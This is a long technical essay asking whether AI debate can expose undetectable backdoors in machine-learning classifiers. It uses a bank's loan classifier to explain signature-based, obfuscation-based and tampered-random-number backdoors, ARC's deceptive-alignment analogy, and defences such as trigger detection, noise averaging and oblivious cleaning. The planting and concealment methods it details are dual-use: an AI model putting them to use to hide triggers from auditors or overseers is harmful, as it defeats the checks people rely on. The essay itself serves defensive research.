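# Can an honest opponent in an AI debate expose planted flaws that an auditor cannot find?

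## What the auditor, the debaters and the judge can each do

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the model's output by slightly altering the input. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions in their field, that some backdoors are undetectable to anyone who examines the finished model without the key and with realistic computing power. In AI debate, a proposed method for supervising AI systems, two AIs argue opposite sides of a claim and a weaker judge, usually a person, decides who wins. Whether a debate could expose such a backdoor depends on what each party can do.

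In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company, called Snoogle, to train a loan classifier. The classifier approves or refuses each application based on the customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank can test its accuracy on held-back applications whose right answers it knows, and Snoogle can hardly cheat on that test. But Snoogle can also build the classifier so that a tiny change to any application, such as in the last digits of the requested amount, guarantees approval. It could then sell the trick to customers, for example by telling someone who wants $20,000 to ask for $20,013.37.

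The accuracy test misses this because such applications almost never occur by chance. If one application in a trillion has the right pattern, a bank that tests ten thousand has about one chance in a hundred million of hitting one. Even then, it would see a single wrong answer among the ordinary ones.

Snoogle is the planter here, and the altered application is a trigger. The bank, or an expert it hires, is the auditor, who inspects or tests a finished model without questioning anyone who might know of a flaw. Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of algorithms, Backdoor and Activate. Backdoor trains on the data and returns a classifier h and a key. Activate takes any input x and the key, and returns a nearby input x′ on which h gives the opposite answer. If the two answers are +1 and −1, then h(x′) = −h(x).

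Ordinary classifiers have similar weak spots that nobody planted, called adversarial examples. These are inputs that the classifier gets wrong after a small, well-chosen change. Anyone may find and exploit them, whereas exploiting the planted ones requires the key. A planter can also add a backdoor to a model that would have had no adversarial examples if it had been trained by the prescribed method.

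### What undetectable means

An auditor with black-box access can query the model and see its outputs. An auditor with white-box access can read the model's complete description, including its weights, the numbers set by training. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), who built one of the 2022 backdoors with ordinary Python libraries, explain in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* why a backdoor is harder to hide from a white-box auditor. Anyone who has the weights can also run the model, so a white-box auditor can do every black-box test and inspect the model's insides as well. The bank's accuracy test uses even less than black-box access, since it looks only at an average. Goldwasser and colleagues have one construction that adds a hidden signature check to any model and stays hidden from an auditor who can only query it. Their other construction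 tampers only with the random numbers used in training and stays hidden even from an auditor who reads every weight.

Both guarantees hold against efficient auditors, whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, n. When n is 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs more than 10³⁰, too many to run in practice. An auditor with unlimited time could search for triggers by trying every input.

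The exact notion is computational indistinguishability, and a game makes it concrete. Someone tosses a coin and hands the auditor either a cleanly trained model or a backdoored one, and the auditor must say which. The auditor's advantage is the gap between two probabilities:

|Pr[auditor flags a backdoored model] − Pr[auditor flags a clean model]|

If an auditor flags 53 of every 100 backdoored models and 50 of every 100 clean ones, its advantage is the difference, 0.03, and it is right 51.5% of the time. An auditor that flags everything catches every backdoor but has an advantage of zero. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient auditor's advantage is negligible, meaning it eventually falls below 1/p(n) for every polynomial p as the security parameter n (roughly, the length of the key) grows. A constant advantage of 0.03 would refute undetectability, as would an advantage of 1/n², but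 an advantage of 2⁻ⁿ, which is less than one in 10³⁰ at n = 100, would not.

### Debate before a weaker judge

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge picks the winner. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal rests on the hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the paper treats as something to test in each setting.

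Recursion extends debate to claims that the judge can't check directly. The debaters split a claim into subclaims and continue with one of them, repeating this until they reach one the judge can check. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting primes. In a small case, a debater called Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to give a count for each half, and the two must add up to seven, so at least one of them is false. Suppose she gives four for 1 to 8, which is right, and three for 9 to 16, which is one too many. Her opponent, Bob, disputes the second count. Alice splits it into one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob disputes the two. She then claims one prime in the pair 13 and 14 and one in the pair 15 and 16. Bob disputes the second pair, so Alice has to say which number is prime. She chooses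 15, and the judge finds that it is 3 × 5.

For the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, the same debate takes a hundred splits, and the judge still only has to add, subtract and test one number. But Bob must know at every split which half holds the false count, so he needs the true counts. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite for finding them takes about 2ⁿᐟ² steps for n-bit numbers, or around 10³⁰ steps at 200 bits.

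The general theorem extends this pattern by replacing the human with a judge that can be any polynomial-time algorithm. Alone, the judge can decide problems in P, the class that efficient algorithms can solve. If one debater may give it a solution to check, it can decide problems in NP. If Bob may then reply, it can decide questions of the form "is there a move by Alice such that, for every reply by Bob, the judge accepts?" With polynomially many alternating moves, it can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the question, however long the computation takes. The theorem assumes optimal play and puts no limit on the debaters' computation.

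Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) showed in *Debate is efficient with your time* that when the debaters have unlimited computing power, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. They use cross-examination, in which Alice writes down the result of every step of a computation, Bob points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. For a circuit of about a million logic gates, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob chose and three more for the gate's claimed output and its two inputs.

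So the debaters have the difficult task. Irving and colleagues say their complexity results are only analogies, and they warn that if one debater, Alice, is much stronger than the other, Bob, she may be able to lie in ways he cannot refute.

A working debate protocol is complete and sound. It is complete if an honest debater defending a true claim wins whatever the opponent does, and sound if an honest opponent defeats a false claim however cleverly it is defended. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) quantify these guarantees by requiring the judge to accept a true claim with probability at least c, which is above one half, and a false claim with probability at most s, which is below one half. If c is 0.7 and s is 0.3, the judge can still be wrong 30% of the time, but repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes errors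 as rare as needed.

The definition of soundness assumes an honest opponent who follows a prescribed strategy, so the guarantee is of little use if no real system could carry out that strategy. In the 2018 model, the strategy may take unlimited computation. The 2023 protocols need only an efficient honest debater, even against a liar with unlimited computing power, but the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. Recursive debate avoids that requirement, but a liar can break an easy question into subclaims so hard that the honest opponent knows there is a flaw and cannot find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) aims to mitigate this problem. The most recent protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), gives an efficient honest opponent a winning strategy against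 every false claim, but whoever defends a claim must use a stable argument, one whose conclusion still holds if the subclaims contain small errors.

### Tampering, misbehaving inputs and wrong outputs

A bank that has grown suspicious of its classifier could claim that Snoogle tampered with it, that the classifier misbehaves on some inputs, or only that it wrongly approved one particular application. People easily confuse these claims, but each requires different evidence.

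A claim that a model was tampered with is a claim about its history. If the backdoor is undetectable, no efficient auditor can establish that claim from the finished model, but the planter can prove it by producing the key. The proof can be short, as Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) show in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. Their backdoor works in the opposite way to the bank's, because adding the key to an input produces a distant input that gets almost the same output. Anyone can verify a key by running the model on two inputs, zero and the key itself, and checking that the outputs are nearly the same. No efficient party without the key can produce one that passes, so Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that honest developers could use the same device to prove that a model is theirs. Without a confession, the evidence of tampering would have to come from the training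 run. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) studies backdoors as a model of AI systems that behave well only during training. In *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, it notes that a defender may be able to use information about how the model was made, even when the finished model contains no detectable sign of a backdoor.

One example is enough to show that a model misbehaves somewhere. The bank could present two nearly identical applications, one refused and one approved. That would not prove tampering, since clean models also have adversarial examples. The gap between showing misbehavior and proving tampering is wider in the networks of Bogdanov and colleagues. Even when trained cleanly, these networks contain pairs of distant inputs with nearly the same output, but no efficient search finds such a pair, and only the planter has one.

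An undetectable backdoor does not necessarily stop people without the key from finding bad inputs. With the signature backdoor, they cannot efficiently find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. With the backdoor that relies on tampered random numbers, Bogdanov and colleagues report that they can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. An honest opponent might therefore prove that this second classifier misbehaves and still have no evidence that anyone planted a flaw. Showing that a model has no bad inputs is much harder, because no single example can prove it.

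Showing that an output is wrong requires only the right answer for that one application. A loan officer who reviews the file may be able to supply it without knowing anything about the classifier. Recognising a trigger is a different task. ARC distinguishes static detection, determining whether a model has a backdoor, from dynamic detection, determining whether the current input is a trigger. Dynamic detection can succeed where static detection fails, though not always. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu modelled dynamic detection as a game between an attacker and a defender. They proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defender can reliably win for polynomial-size circuits, a class about as expressive as neural networks.

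It is sometimes possible to get the right answer from a flawed model without detecting the flaw. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, explain the idea with a program that adds numbers modulo n and fails on a random 15% of inputs. Instead of asking directly for 37 + 45 modulo 100, a user picks a random number, say 12, asks the program for 37 + 12 and 45 − 12, and then asks it to add the two results, 49 and 33. Each of the three replies has an 85% chance of being correct, so the procedure succeeds at least about 61% of the time. If the user repeats it with many random numbers, the majority answer is almost surely 82, and a different direct reply from the program is almost surely wrong. The method works because a sum can be computed from other, randomly chosen sums. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend it to models whose true answers are close to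 certain simple functions, such as linear ones and polynomials. It is doubtful that creditworthiness is close to such a function.

### Where a gain could come from

The auditor cannot find the planted flaws because it lacks the key, and the honest opponent lacks it too. Both are efficient and can read the same weights, so holding a debate does not help by itself. If neither debater has the key and the judge follows an efficient rule, the auditor could run the whole debate alone, playing both sides, and use the verdict as a test of the model. Undetectability already rules out finding the flaws with any such test.

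Any gain therefore has to come from something the auditor did not have. The dishonest debater may have the key and be required to answer questions about the model. The honest debater may see the training records or know more about the subject. The rules may also determine who loses when neither side can settle a point.

Irving and colleagues ran the first debate experiment on images of handwritten digits. A judge program that saw six random pixels of a digit identified it correctly 59.4% of the time. When two debaters chose the six pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one announced in advance, the judge chose the true digit 88.9% of the time. The judge did better because the debaters could see the whole image. An honest opponent examining the bank's classifier cannot see the key, and the question is whether arguing with someone who may have it can make up for that.

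## A loan application that carries a hidden signature

The signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues works on any classifier because it leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a second mechanism. That mechanism checks digital signatures, the technology a phone uses to confirm that a software update comes from its maker.

A signature scheme has two keys. The planter keeps the signing key secret and uses it to turn any message into a string of bits called a signature. Anyone with the verification key, which may be public, can check that a signature fits a message. Without the signing key, no efficient party can produce a new valid signature, even after seeing valid ones on many messages of its choice. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on that assumption.

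### Hiding the signature

Goldwasser and colleagues start with a cruder version that uses a checksum. Snoogle divides the numbers in an application into n groups and picks a secret string of n bits, one for each group. The altered classifier counts the non-negative numbers in each group, and the application passes if every count is odd or even as that group's secret bit specifies. For n = 20, about one application in a million passes by chance. Anyone who knows the secret string can make any application pass by flipping the sign of at most one number in each group. But anyone who inspects the network can read the string, and someone who collects enough triggered applications can work it out.

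The real construction replaces the checksum with a signature. It treats an application as a string of bits with three parts: w, which is nearly all of it, a single bit y for the answer the customer wants, and n low-order bits z that have room for a signature. If h is the original classifier and vk is the verification key, the altered classifier h̃ computes

h̃(w, y, z) = (−1)^y if z is a valid signature on (w, y) under vk, and h(w, y, z) otherwise.

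To get a loan approved, Snoogle sets y to 0, signs (w, 0) with the signing key and replaces z with the signature. The altered application differs from the customer's in at most n + 1 bits, and h̃ returns +1 whatever h would have returned.

An amount like $20,013.37 is too short to carry a signature. Its last four digits allow only 10,000 combinations, and the bank could try them all. A widely used type of signature takes 512 bits, so Snoogle needs a longer application, perhaps one with a scanned payslip attached. The signature and the answer bit would then fit into the lowest brightness bit of 513 pixels, where nobody would see them.

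The signature check can also be built into a neural network, because any circuit of logic gates has an equivalent network of the same depth. With signatures based on lattice problems, the check needs only four layers and runs alongside the original network. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) reports that later researchers extended the construction to image classifiers.

### Why queries and examples do not help

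The two classifiers can differ only on applications that contain a valid signature. If an efficient auditor could find such an application, anyone could use that auditor to forge signatures by building h̃ from the public verification key, running the auditor on it, and reading the signature off the application it returns. Since no efficient forger exists, no such auditor exists. Building h̃ requires only the verification key, so the argument holds even if the auditor reads every weight. An auditor who can only submit queries gets the same replies from h and h̃, except with negligible probability, and so cannot tell them apart.

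Suppose the bank buys a hundred triggered applications from Snoogle under false names. These could be enough for the bank to start making its own if the backdoor uses a checksum, but they don't help if it uses a signature, because each signature fits only one application. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability. A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing triggered inputs, even for applications the attacker chooses, adds at most a negligible amount to the attacker's chance of producing a new pair of nearby inputs with opposite answers. The definition compares the chances with and without triggered examples because the original classifier may have ordinary adversarial examples that anyone can find. It also bars the attacker from handing back a triggered input it has already received.

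The proof turns an attacker that relies on triggered applications into a second attacker that doesn't need them. The second attacker generates a fresh pair of keys, puts the new verification key into the classifier in place of Snoogle's, and signs whatever applications the first attacker asks for. The first attacker's final answer can't contain a new signature, since that would be a forgery. The answer must therefore exploit a weakness of the original classifier, so it works equally well on the version with Snoogle's key.

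### An opponent who can read the weights

All this protects Snoogle from a bank that can only submit applications. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the network, and accept that such a reader may find it. The lattice version looks more like an ordinary trained network, but they could not prove it undetectable.

Suppose the honest opponent in a debate has the weights. It shows the judge a block of the network that checks signatures and can override the loan decision. Snoogle's side might reply that the block is a watermark, which has some basis, since researchers have also proposed cryptographic backdoors for watermarking. The key swap from the non-replicability proof suggests an answer. The opponent generates its own pair of keys, puts its verification key into a copy of the network, signs a hopeless application and shows the judge that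 the copy approves it. Only the verification key has changed, so the judge can conclude that whoever holds the signing key for the original network controls the bank's lending. The opponent doesn't need Snoogle's signing key for this demonstration, but it still can't produce an application that triggers the backdoor in Snoogle's own version.

The opponent can expose this flaw because it has access to the model's weights. An auditor with the same access could find the same block, swap the key in the same way and report it all without a debate. Debate might help a judge who could not follow the report, but it would not uncover anything the auditor would miss. Once someone has found the verification key, the bank can also check every incoming application for a valid signature, or remove the block.

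Retraining is a less reliable remedy. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network, with one extra layer and a modest increase in size, so that gradient descent never changes it. Gradient descent, the standard training method, estimates how a tiny change to each weight alone would affect the error. The rebuilt network has enough redundancy that changing any single weight has no effect, so every estimate is zero. A bank that tried to retrain the network would notice that its weights had not changed.

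### Scrambling the network

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) again remove the advantage of reading the weights. They use indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a circuit into a form that computes the same function but is very hard to understand. If two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

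Obfuscation alone does not hide the signature check, because its guarantee covers only circuits that agree on every input, and h and h̃ disagree on some signed applications. Kalavasis and colleagues solve this problem with a pseudorandom generator, an efficient function that stretches a short random seed into a string twice as long. No efficient algorithm can tell the stretched string from a random one. The planter picks a secret seed, stretches it and stores only the stretched string in the classifier. The backdoor activates when an application's low-order bits contain both a seed that stretches to the stored string and a valid signature on the high-order bits.

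No efficient auditor can tell the backdoored classifier from the clean one, even by reading every weight. If the planter had stored a truly random string instead of the stretched seed, almost certainly no seed would match it, because with 128-bit seeds the generator can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings. The backdoor could then never be triggered, so that classifier would agree with the clean one on every input, and obfuscation would make the two indistinguishable. Replacing the random string with the stretched seed is also undetectable, because anyone who noticed the change could tell the generator's output from a random string, which no efficient algorithm can do. The signature is needed for non-replicability, since without it a single triggered application would reveal the seed.

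The procedure trains a network, converts it to a circuit, adds the backdoor, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. Kalavasis and colleagues also sketch a version for language models, in which the wording of a prompt conceals the seed and a match switches control to a second, malicious model. They leave out the signature in that version, so that backdoor is replicable.

The drawback is that honest developers must also obfuscate their networks. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that companies have reason to do so, to protect trade secrets and private training data. Bogdanov and colleagues object that the constructions are far from practical, and that the clean models are contrived because even they must contain obfuscated circuits. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* also calls this kind of obfuscation impractical.

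The objection matters for a debate. Nobody can tell an obfuscated backdoored network from an obfuscated clean one, but the theorem does not rule out detecting that a network is obfuscated. A bank that expected an ordinary network could refuse an obfuscated one, and a judge could rule against any developer who would not show the network in its original form. That rule would catch every backdoor of this type, but it would also condemn an honest developer with trade secrets to protect, so in the terms of debate theory it gives soundness but loses completeness.

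### When a triggered application arrives

The bank may need to know only whether the application on its desk is a trigger, rather than whether the whole classifier has a backdoor. With the plain signature backdoor, the honest opponent can find out without the weights by flipping one bit of the application and submitting it again. The changed application would have a valid signature only if the opponent had forged one by accident, so the signature check almost certainly fails and the classifier gives the judgment it would have given without the backdoor. The judge then sees two payslips that look identical, one attached to an approved loan and the other to a refused loan.

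Goldwasser and colleagues mention that a planter could use error-correcting codes to make sturdier triggers that survive small changes. The general question is whether a defender can recognise a trigger no matter how the attacker built the backdoor. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* answers it for the following game.

The attacker knows the defender's method and picks a distribution of inputs and an original function f, which answers 0 or 1. The trigger x\* is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker replaces f with a function f\* that gives the opposite answer on x\* but disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs. Half the time the defender receives f and a random input, and half the time it receives f\* and x\*. The defender can read the full description of the function it receives and see the function's answers on random inputs. It must then decide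 which case it is in.

The game is interesting only if the trigger is chosen at random. Otherwise the attacker could take two functions that differ on one input and treat either one as the original, and the defender could not tell which was which.

When the defender has unlimited time, its best chance of winning depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions the attacker may use. This is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way, and it governs how many examples a learner needs. If the VC dimension is d, the defender's best chance of winning is 1 − Θ(dε), or one half if that is larger. Its chance of failing grows in proportion to d times ε until it reaches one half, the same as guessing.

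The defender can win by retraining many times and taking a vote. It draws about 1/(5ε) examples of the suspect function's answers, uses them to predict the answer on the given input, and repeats this with fresh examples. If most predictions disagree with the suspect function's answer, the defender flags the input. Each batch has at most a one in five chance of including an input on which f and f\* differ, so most batches contain only answers that match f. With d = 1,000 and ε at one in a million, each batch has about 200,000 examples and the defender wins at least 98.5% of the time. With ε at one in a thousand, an attacker can keep any defender's win rate to about 50%.

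For the bank, this would mean training new classifiers on Snoogle's answers and checking how they classify the suspicious application, which wouldn't require knowing who actually repays loans. The prediction method behind the theorem takes exponential time, but an efficient learning algorithm can replace it where one exists. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defender can protect every class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from random examples.

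The converse is false, and defending can take much less computation than learning. Consider decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and suppose that all inputs are equally likely. To change the answer on very few inputs, the attacker needs an end point that very few inputs reach, which must lie many questions deep in the tree. The defender therefore only needs to count questions. For a tree with 1,000 end points and a tolerated error of 1%, it flags any input that goes through 17 or more different questions. Each end point at that depth receives at most one input in 131,072, so together they receive fewer than 1% of innocent inputs. The guarantee applies if f and f\* differ on fewer than one input in ten billion.

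An honest opponent could show that evidence to a judge, who can read 17 questions and see how odd the path is, but evidence from neural networks is rarely this easy to read.

### How an efficient defender loses

For circuits of polynomial size, Christiano and colleagues give the attacker a strategy that no efficient defender can beat. It uses a pseudorandom function, whose answers look like coin tosses to anyone without its secret key K. The function is also puncturable, which means the attacker can make a damaged key that gives the right answer on every input except x\*. The right answer on x\* still looks like a coin toss, even to someone who has the damaged key.

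The original f is an obfuscated circuit that contains the key K. The backdoored f\* is an obfuscated circuit that contains the damaged key, with the wrong answer for x\* written in separately. A third circuit, which contains the damaged key and the right answer for x\*, shows why the defender can't tell f from f\*. It computes the same function as f, so obfuscation hides the difference between those two. It differs from f\* only in the answer for x\*, and either answer looks like a coin toss to anyone who has only the damaged key. Any efficient defender trying to distinguish f from f\* therefore does only negligibly better than guessing, even though it has the input on which they disagree.

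With the undamaged key, the task would be trivial because the defender could compute the right answer for x\* and compare it with the answer that f\* gives. This is the reasoning behind ARC's point about using information on how a model was made. An honest opponent in a debate has neither K nor, unless the rules provide it, any record of how the attacker used K, and being shown the trigger does not make up for lacking them.

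It is less clear how much this theorem should worry the bank. The attacker chooses both f and f\*, and picks an f whose answers look random. A loan classifier has to predict who will repay, so the theorem leaves open whether an efficient defence exists for useful classifiers. ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce obfuscation that precise, though Snoogle need not rely on ordinary training. ARC also takes seriously the possibility that trained networks are obfuscated in a looser sense.

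The game also leaves out any knowledge of the subject that an opponent could bring. The defender sees only the suspect function's answers, never the true ones. An opponent who knows about lending could point out that the payslip shows an income of $900 a month and the repayments come to $1,100. That would be reason enough to refuse the loan, whether or not the application is a trigger.

### Adding noise

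The bank could also try to make triggers useless without looking for them. Goldwasser and colleagues propose making many copies of each application, adding a little random noise to each copy, and averaging the classifier's scores. Noise ruins a plain signature, so nearly every copy gets the same result as it would from the original classifier.

For any classifier with scores between −1 and 1, however maliciously it was built, the averaged scores of two inputs x and x′ provably differ by at most (e√2/σ) · ‖x − x′‖, where σ is the size of the noise and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs. Averaging can also make the scores less accurate. If the inputs are spread evenly over some region, the true score changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the application consists of d numbers, then averaging adds at most 2Lσ√d to the error. Doubling the noise therefore halves the limit on a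 trigger's effect but doubles the limit on the added error.

The bound is of little use for the payslip. A trigger that changes 513 pixels by one brightness level each moves the application by √513, or about 23. To guarantee that such a trigger shifts the score by less than 1, the bank would need noise of about 87 brightness levels on a scale of 256, which would make the payslip hard to read. Much less noise would defeat the plain signature, but the bank doesn't know whether that is what it faces. If Snoogle knows how much noise the bank will add, it can design triggers that still work.

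*Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), lecture notes from an MIT course, gives a related guarantee for classifiers that answer only yes or no. If a share p of the noisy copies produces the majority answer, that answer stays the same for every input within a distance of σ · Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The distance is about σ when p is 84% and about σ/40 when p is 51%. A stable answer can still be wrong. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that a planter targeting one particular application can corrupt the classifier on everything near it. All the noisy copies then agree on the wrong answer, and the classifier's overall accuracy barely changes.

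### Removing a backdoor without finding it

To avoid that trap, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues query the model far from the suspicious input. They compare their approach to washing hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone has seen them. To succeed, the cleaned answers must be accurate and nearly the same as those of a model that the planter had no part in. The only security assumption is about the true answers, which the planter can't change. The suspect model must also be accurate on average, but the bank can test that with a few labelled examples.

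The method extends the trick of computing one sum from other, random sums. Alam and Saalmann describe a version for polynomials. Suppose the right answer for two numbers a and b is ab + 3, modulo 101, but the user knows only that it is a polynomial of degree 2. The user wants the answer for (4, 5), where the planter has made the model return 90. The user picks a random direction, say (2, 1), and asks about the points one, two and three steps away: (6, 6), (8, 7) and (10, 8). The model returns 39, 59 and 83. Only one polynomial of degree 2 in the number of steps fits those three values, and at zero steps it gives 23, the right answer.

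Each of the three points is completely random on its own, so the planter can't corrupt them without making the model less accurate in general. If the model is wrong on at most one input in nine, all three replies are right at least two thirds of the time, and repeating the procedure with new directions makes the majority answer reliable. In a debate, an opponent could use the same three replies to show the judge that the model's answers are inconsistent. The judge would have to accept that the true function is a polynomial of degree 2, but would not need the key, the weights or the right answer.

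The guarantees are weaker for ordinary real numbers. When the true answers are close to a linear function of n numbers, the basic method of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries does not grow with n. But errors grow in proportion to n. To guarantee an answer within 0.1 for an application with 1,000 numbers, the suspect model has to be within 0.000005 of the truth on most inputs. If the noise in the true answers is benign, a refined method lets errors grow in proportion to n^0.9 instead. The gain is modest. For 1,000 numbers, ignoring constants, it cuts the growth from a factor of 1,000 to about 500.

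Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues can also clean a whole model at once when the function it should compute is close to a shallow decision tree, or to a function of only a few of its inputs. They use the suspect model to find which combinations of inputs matter, then estimate the weight of each combination from trusted examples. The cleaned model keeps nothing else from the suspect one. A bank's lending policy might well resemble a shallow decision tree, which is a short list of yes-or-no questions. But the result requires every possible input to be equally likely, which is not true of real loan applications.

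This work fits the bank's situation better than the trigger-spotting game in one respect, because the attacker picks the input, just as Snoogle's customers decide what to submit. In the game, the trigger is chosen at random. However, the method's guarantee is weaker. It produces an answer that is accurate on average and that the planter did not control, but that answer may be wrong for a given application.

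Alam and Saalmann list questions that remained open in April 2026, including what structure the truth must have for such cleaning to work and whether noise and random queries could be combined. They also ask whether natural language has any useful structure of this kind. A sum can be split into random sums, but nobody has shown how to recover the answer to an English question from the answers to random other questions.

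## A classifier built with tampered random numbers

Unlike the signature backdoor, the other construction of Goldwasser and colleagues adds no mechanism to the classifier. Snoogle runs the training method the bank asked for on the bank's own data, and cheats only when it draws the random numbers the method starts from.

Rahimi and Recht introduced that method, random Fourier features, in 2007 as a cheap substitute for methods that compare each new case with the training examples. An application is a list x of d numbers. Snoogle draws m random directions, each a list of d numbers from the standard bell curve, and m random offsets between 0 and 1. The direction gᵢ and the offset bᵢ turn the application into one feature:

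φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

The inner product ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ multiplies each number in x by the matching number in gᵢ and adds up the results. As x moves in the direction gᵢ, the feature φᵢ(x) rises and falls between −1 and 1. Training keeps the directions and offsets fixed and only chooses a weight wᵢ for each feature. The classifier approves the loan if the weighted sum w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x) is positive.

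### Shifting every wave by half a cycle

To plant the backdoor, Snoogle first picks a secret key k, a list of d numbers that are mostly zero. It then draws directions that look like ordinary random ones, except that ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ almost always lands very close to a half-integer, such as −1.5, 0.5 or 3.5. To trigger the backdoor, Snoogle adds the key to an application. This moves every wave by a whole number of cycles plus half a cycle, and half a cycle turns a peak into a trough:

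φᵢ(x + k) ≈ −φᵢ(x)

Suppose a classifier has three features with values 0.8, −0.3 and 0.5 and weights −1, 2 and 1. The weighted sum is −0.9, so the bank refuses the loan. Adding the key reverses the sign of all three features, so the sum becomes 0.9 and the bank approves the loan. The sum changes sign whatever the weights are, so the backdoor works even if Snoogle trains the weights with a method designed to resist adversarial examples.

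The key can be small. For an application with 10,000 numbers, one version of the construction changes 100 of them and moves the application a distance of 20.

### What an auditor would have to solve

The tampered directions fall into thin, evenly spaced layers when measured along the key, rather than forming a smooth bell curve. Cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". At right angles to the key, the directions look ordinary. An auditor would see the layers immediately with the key, but wouldn't know which direction to measure without it. The usual summary statistics don't help much, because cutting a bell curve into many thin layers barely changes its mean and variance.

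Finding the layers is a version of a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. The solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a list of bell-curve numbers and z lies between 0 and 1. Either every z is random, or there is a secret direction s such that

z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1)

Here γ is a fixed scale, e is a small random error, and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. The solver must determine which of the two it has received. Bruna, Regev and two colleagues introduced the problem in 2021. They proved that an efficient solution would also give an efficient way to find unusually short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers depends on that task being hard. Snoogle's directions are, in effect, the lists y for which z is close to one half.

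If an auditor could tell tampered classifiers from honest ones, anyone could use the auditor to test whether a batch of directions of unknown origin had layers. They would install the directions as a classifier's first layer, train the weights on the bank's data and show the auditor the result. No efficient algorithm can perform this test if Continuous Learning With Errors is hard.

For the same reason, Snoogle can safely disclose its random numbers. The directions and offsets are the weights of the first layer, so an auditor who reads the network has already seen them. Snoogle could also hand over the training data and a cryptographic proof that it followed the method exactly, and the auditor would still be no better able to detect the tampering. To prevent tampering, the bank would need some control over where the numbers come from, for instance by generating them jointly with Snoogle.

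Unlike the signature backdoor, this one uses the same key for every application, which is a weakness. A bank that has one triggered application and its original can subtract one from the other to get the key. It can then trigger the backdoor at will. It also has proof of tampering, because an honest classifier has no such key. In an honest classifier with 1,200 features, the chance that a given vector brings every ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ within 0.1 of a half-integer is 0.2¹²⁰⁰, or about one in 10⁸³⁹, and no search through small vectors could overcome those odds.

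Goldwasser and colleagues also sketch a version for networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The network adds up the outputs of many units with random weights and compares the total with a threshold. The planter draws weights that vary slightly more along one secret direction with few non-zero entries. Moving an input in that direction spreads out the values that reach the units, and because the units discard the negative ones, the total rises past the threshold. Detecting the extra variance is called sparse PCA (principal component analysis), and the belief that this is hard rests on a conjecture about finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random graph. The guarantee is weaker than for Fourier features. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that the auditor's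 advantage goes to zero as the network grows but is not negligible in the cryptographic sense.

### Building it in Python

Goldwasser and colleagues published proofs but no code. In September 2026 Collins and colleagues built the Fourier-feature backdoor. The hard part was drawing the directions. Their simple sampler draws ordinary random directions and discards those that miss a half-integer. At its loosest setting, it discards about four out of five. With a tight tolerance and a larger key, it can need 10 to 100 million draws. They also derived an exact sampler that picks a layer, then a position within it, and discards nothing.

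In the main experiment, each input had 64 numbers, the key changed ten of them, and the classifier had 1,200 features and 6,000 training examples. The backdoored classifier was right 68.8% of the time and a clean one 68.4%. Adding the real key reversed 86.9% of the answers, though another table in the paper gives 82.8% for the same settings. A random fake key reversed 48.9%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

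In theory, the key should reverse the classifier's answer nearly every time. Collins and colleagues attributed the lower rate they saw to their choice of tolerance. They had accepted directions whose product with the key was within 1/10 of a half-integer. Over 1,200 features, their bound on the combined error was √1200/10, or about 3.5, which could exceed the margin of a narrow decision. With a tolerance of 1/1000, the bound fell to 0.035, and the key reversed 99.8% of answers with the simple sampler and 99.9% with the exact one.

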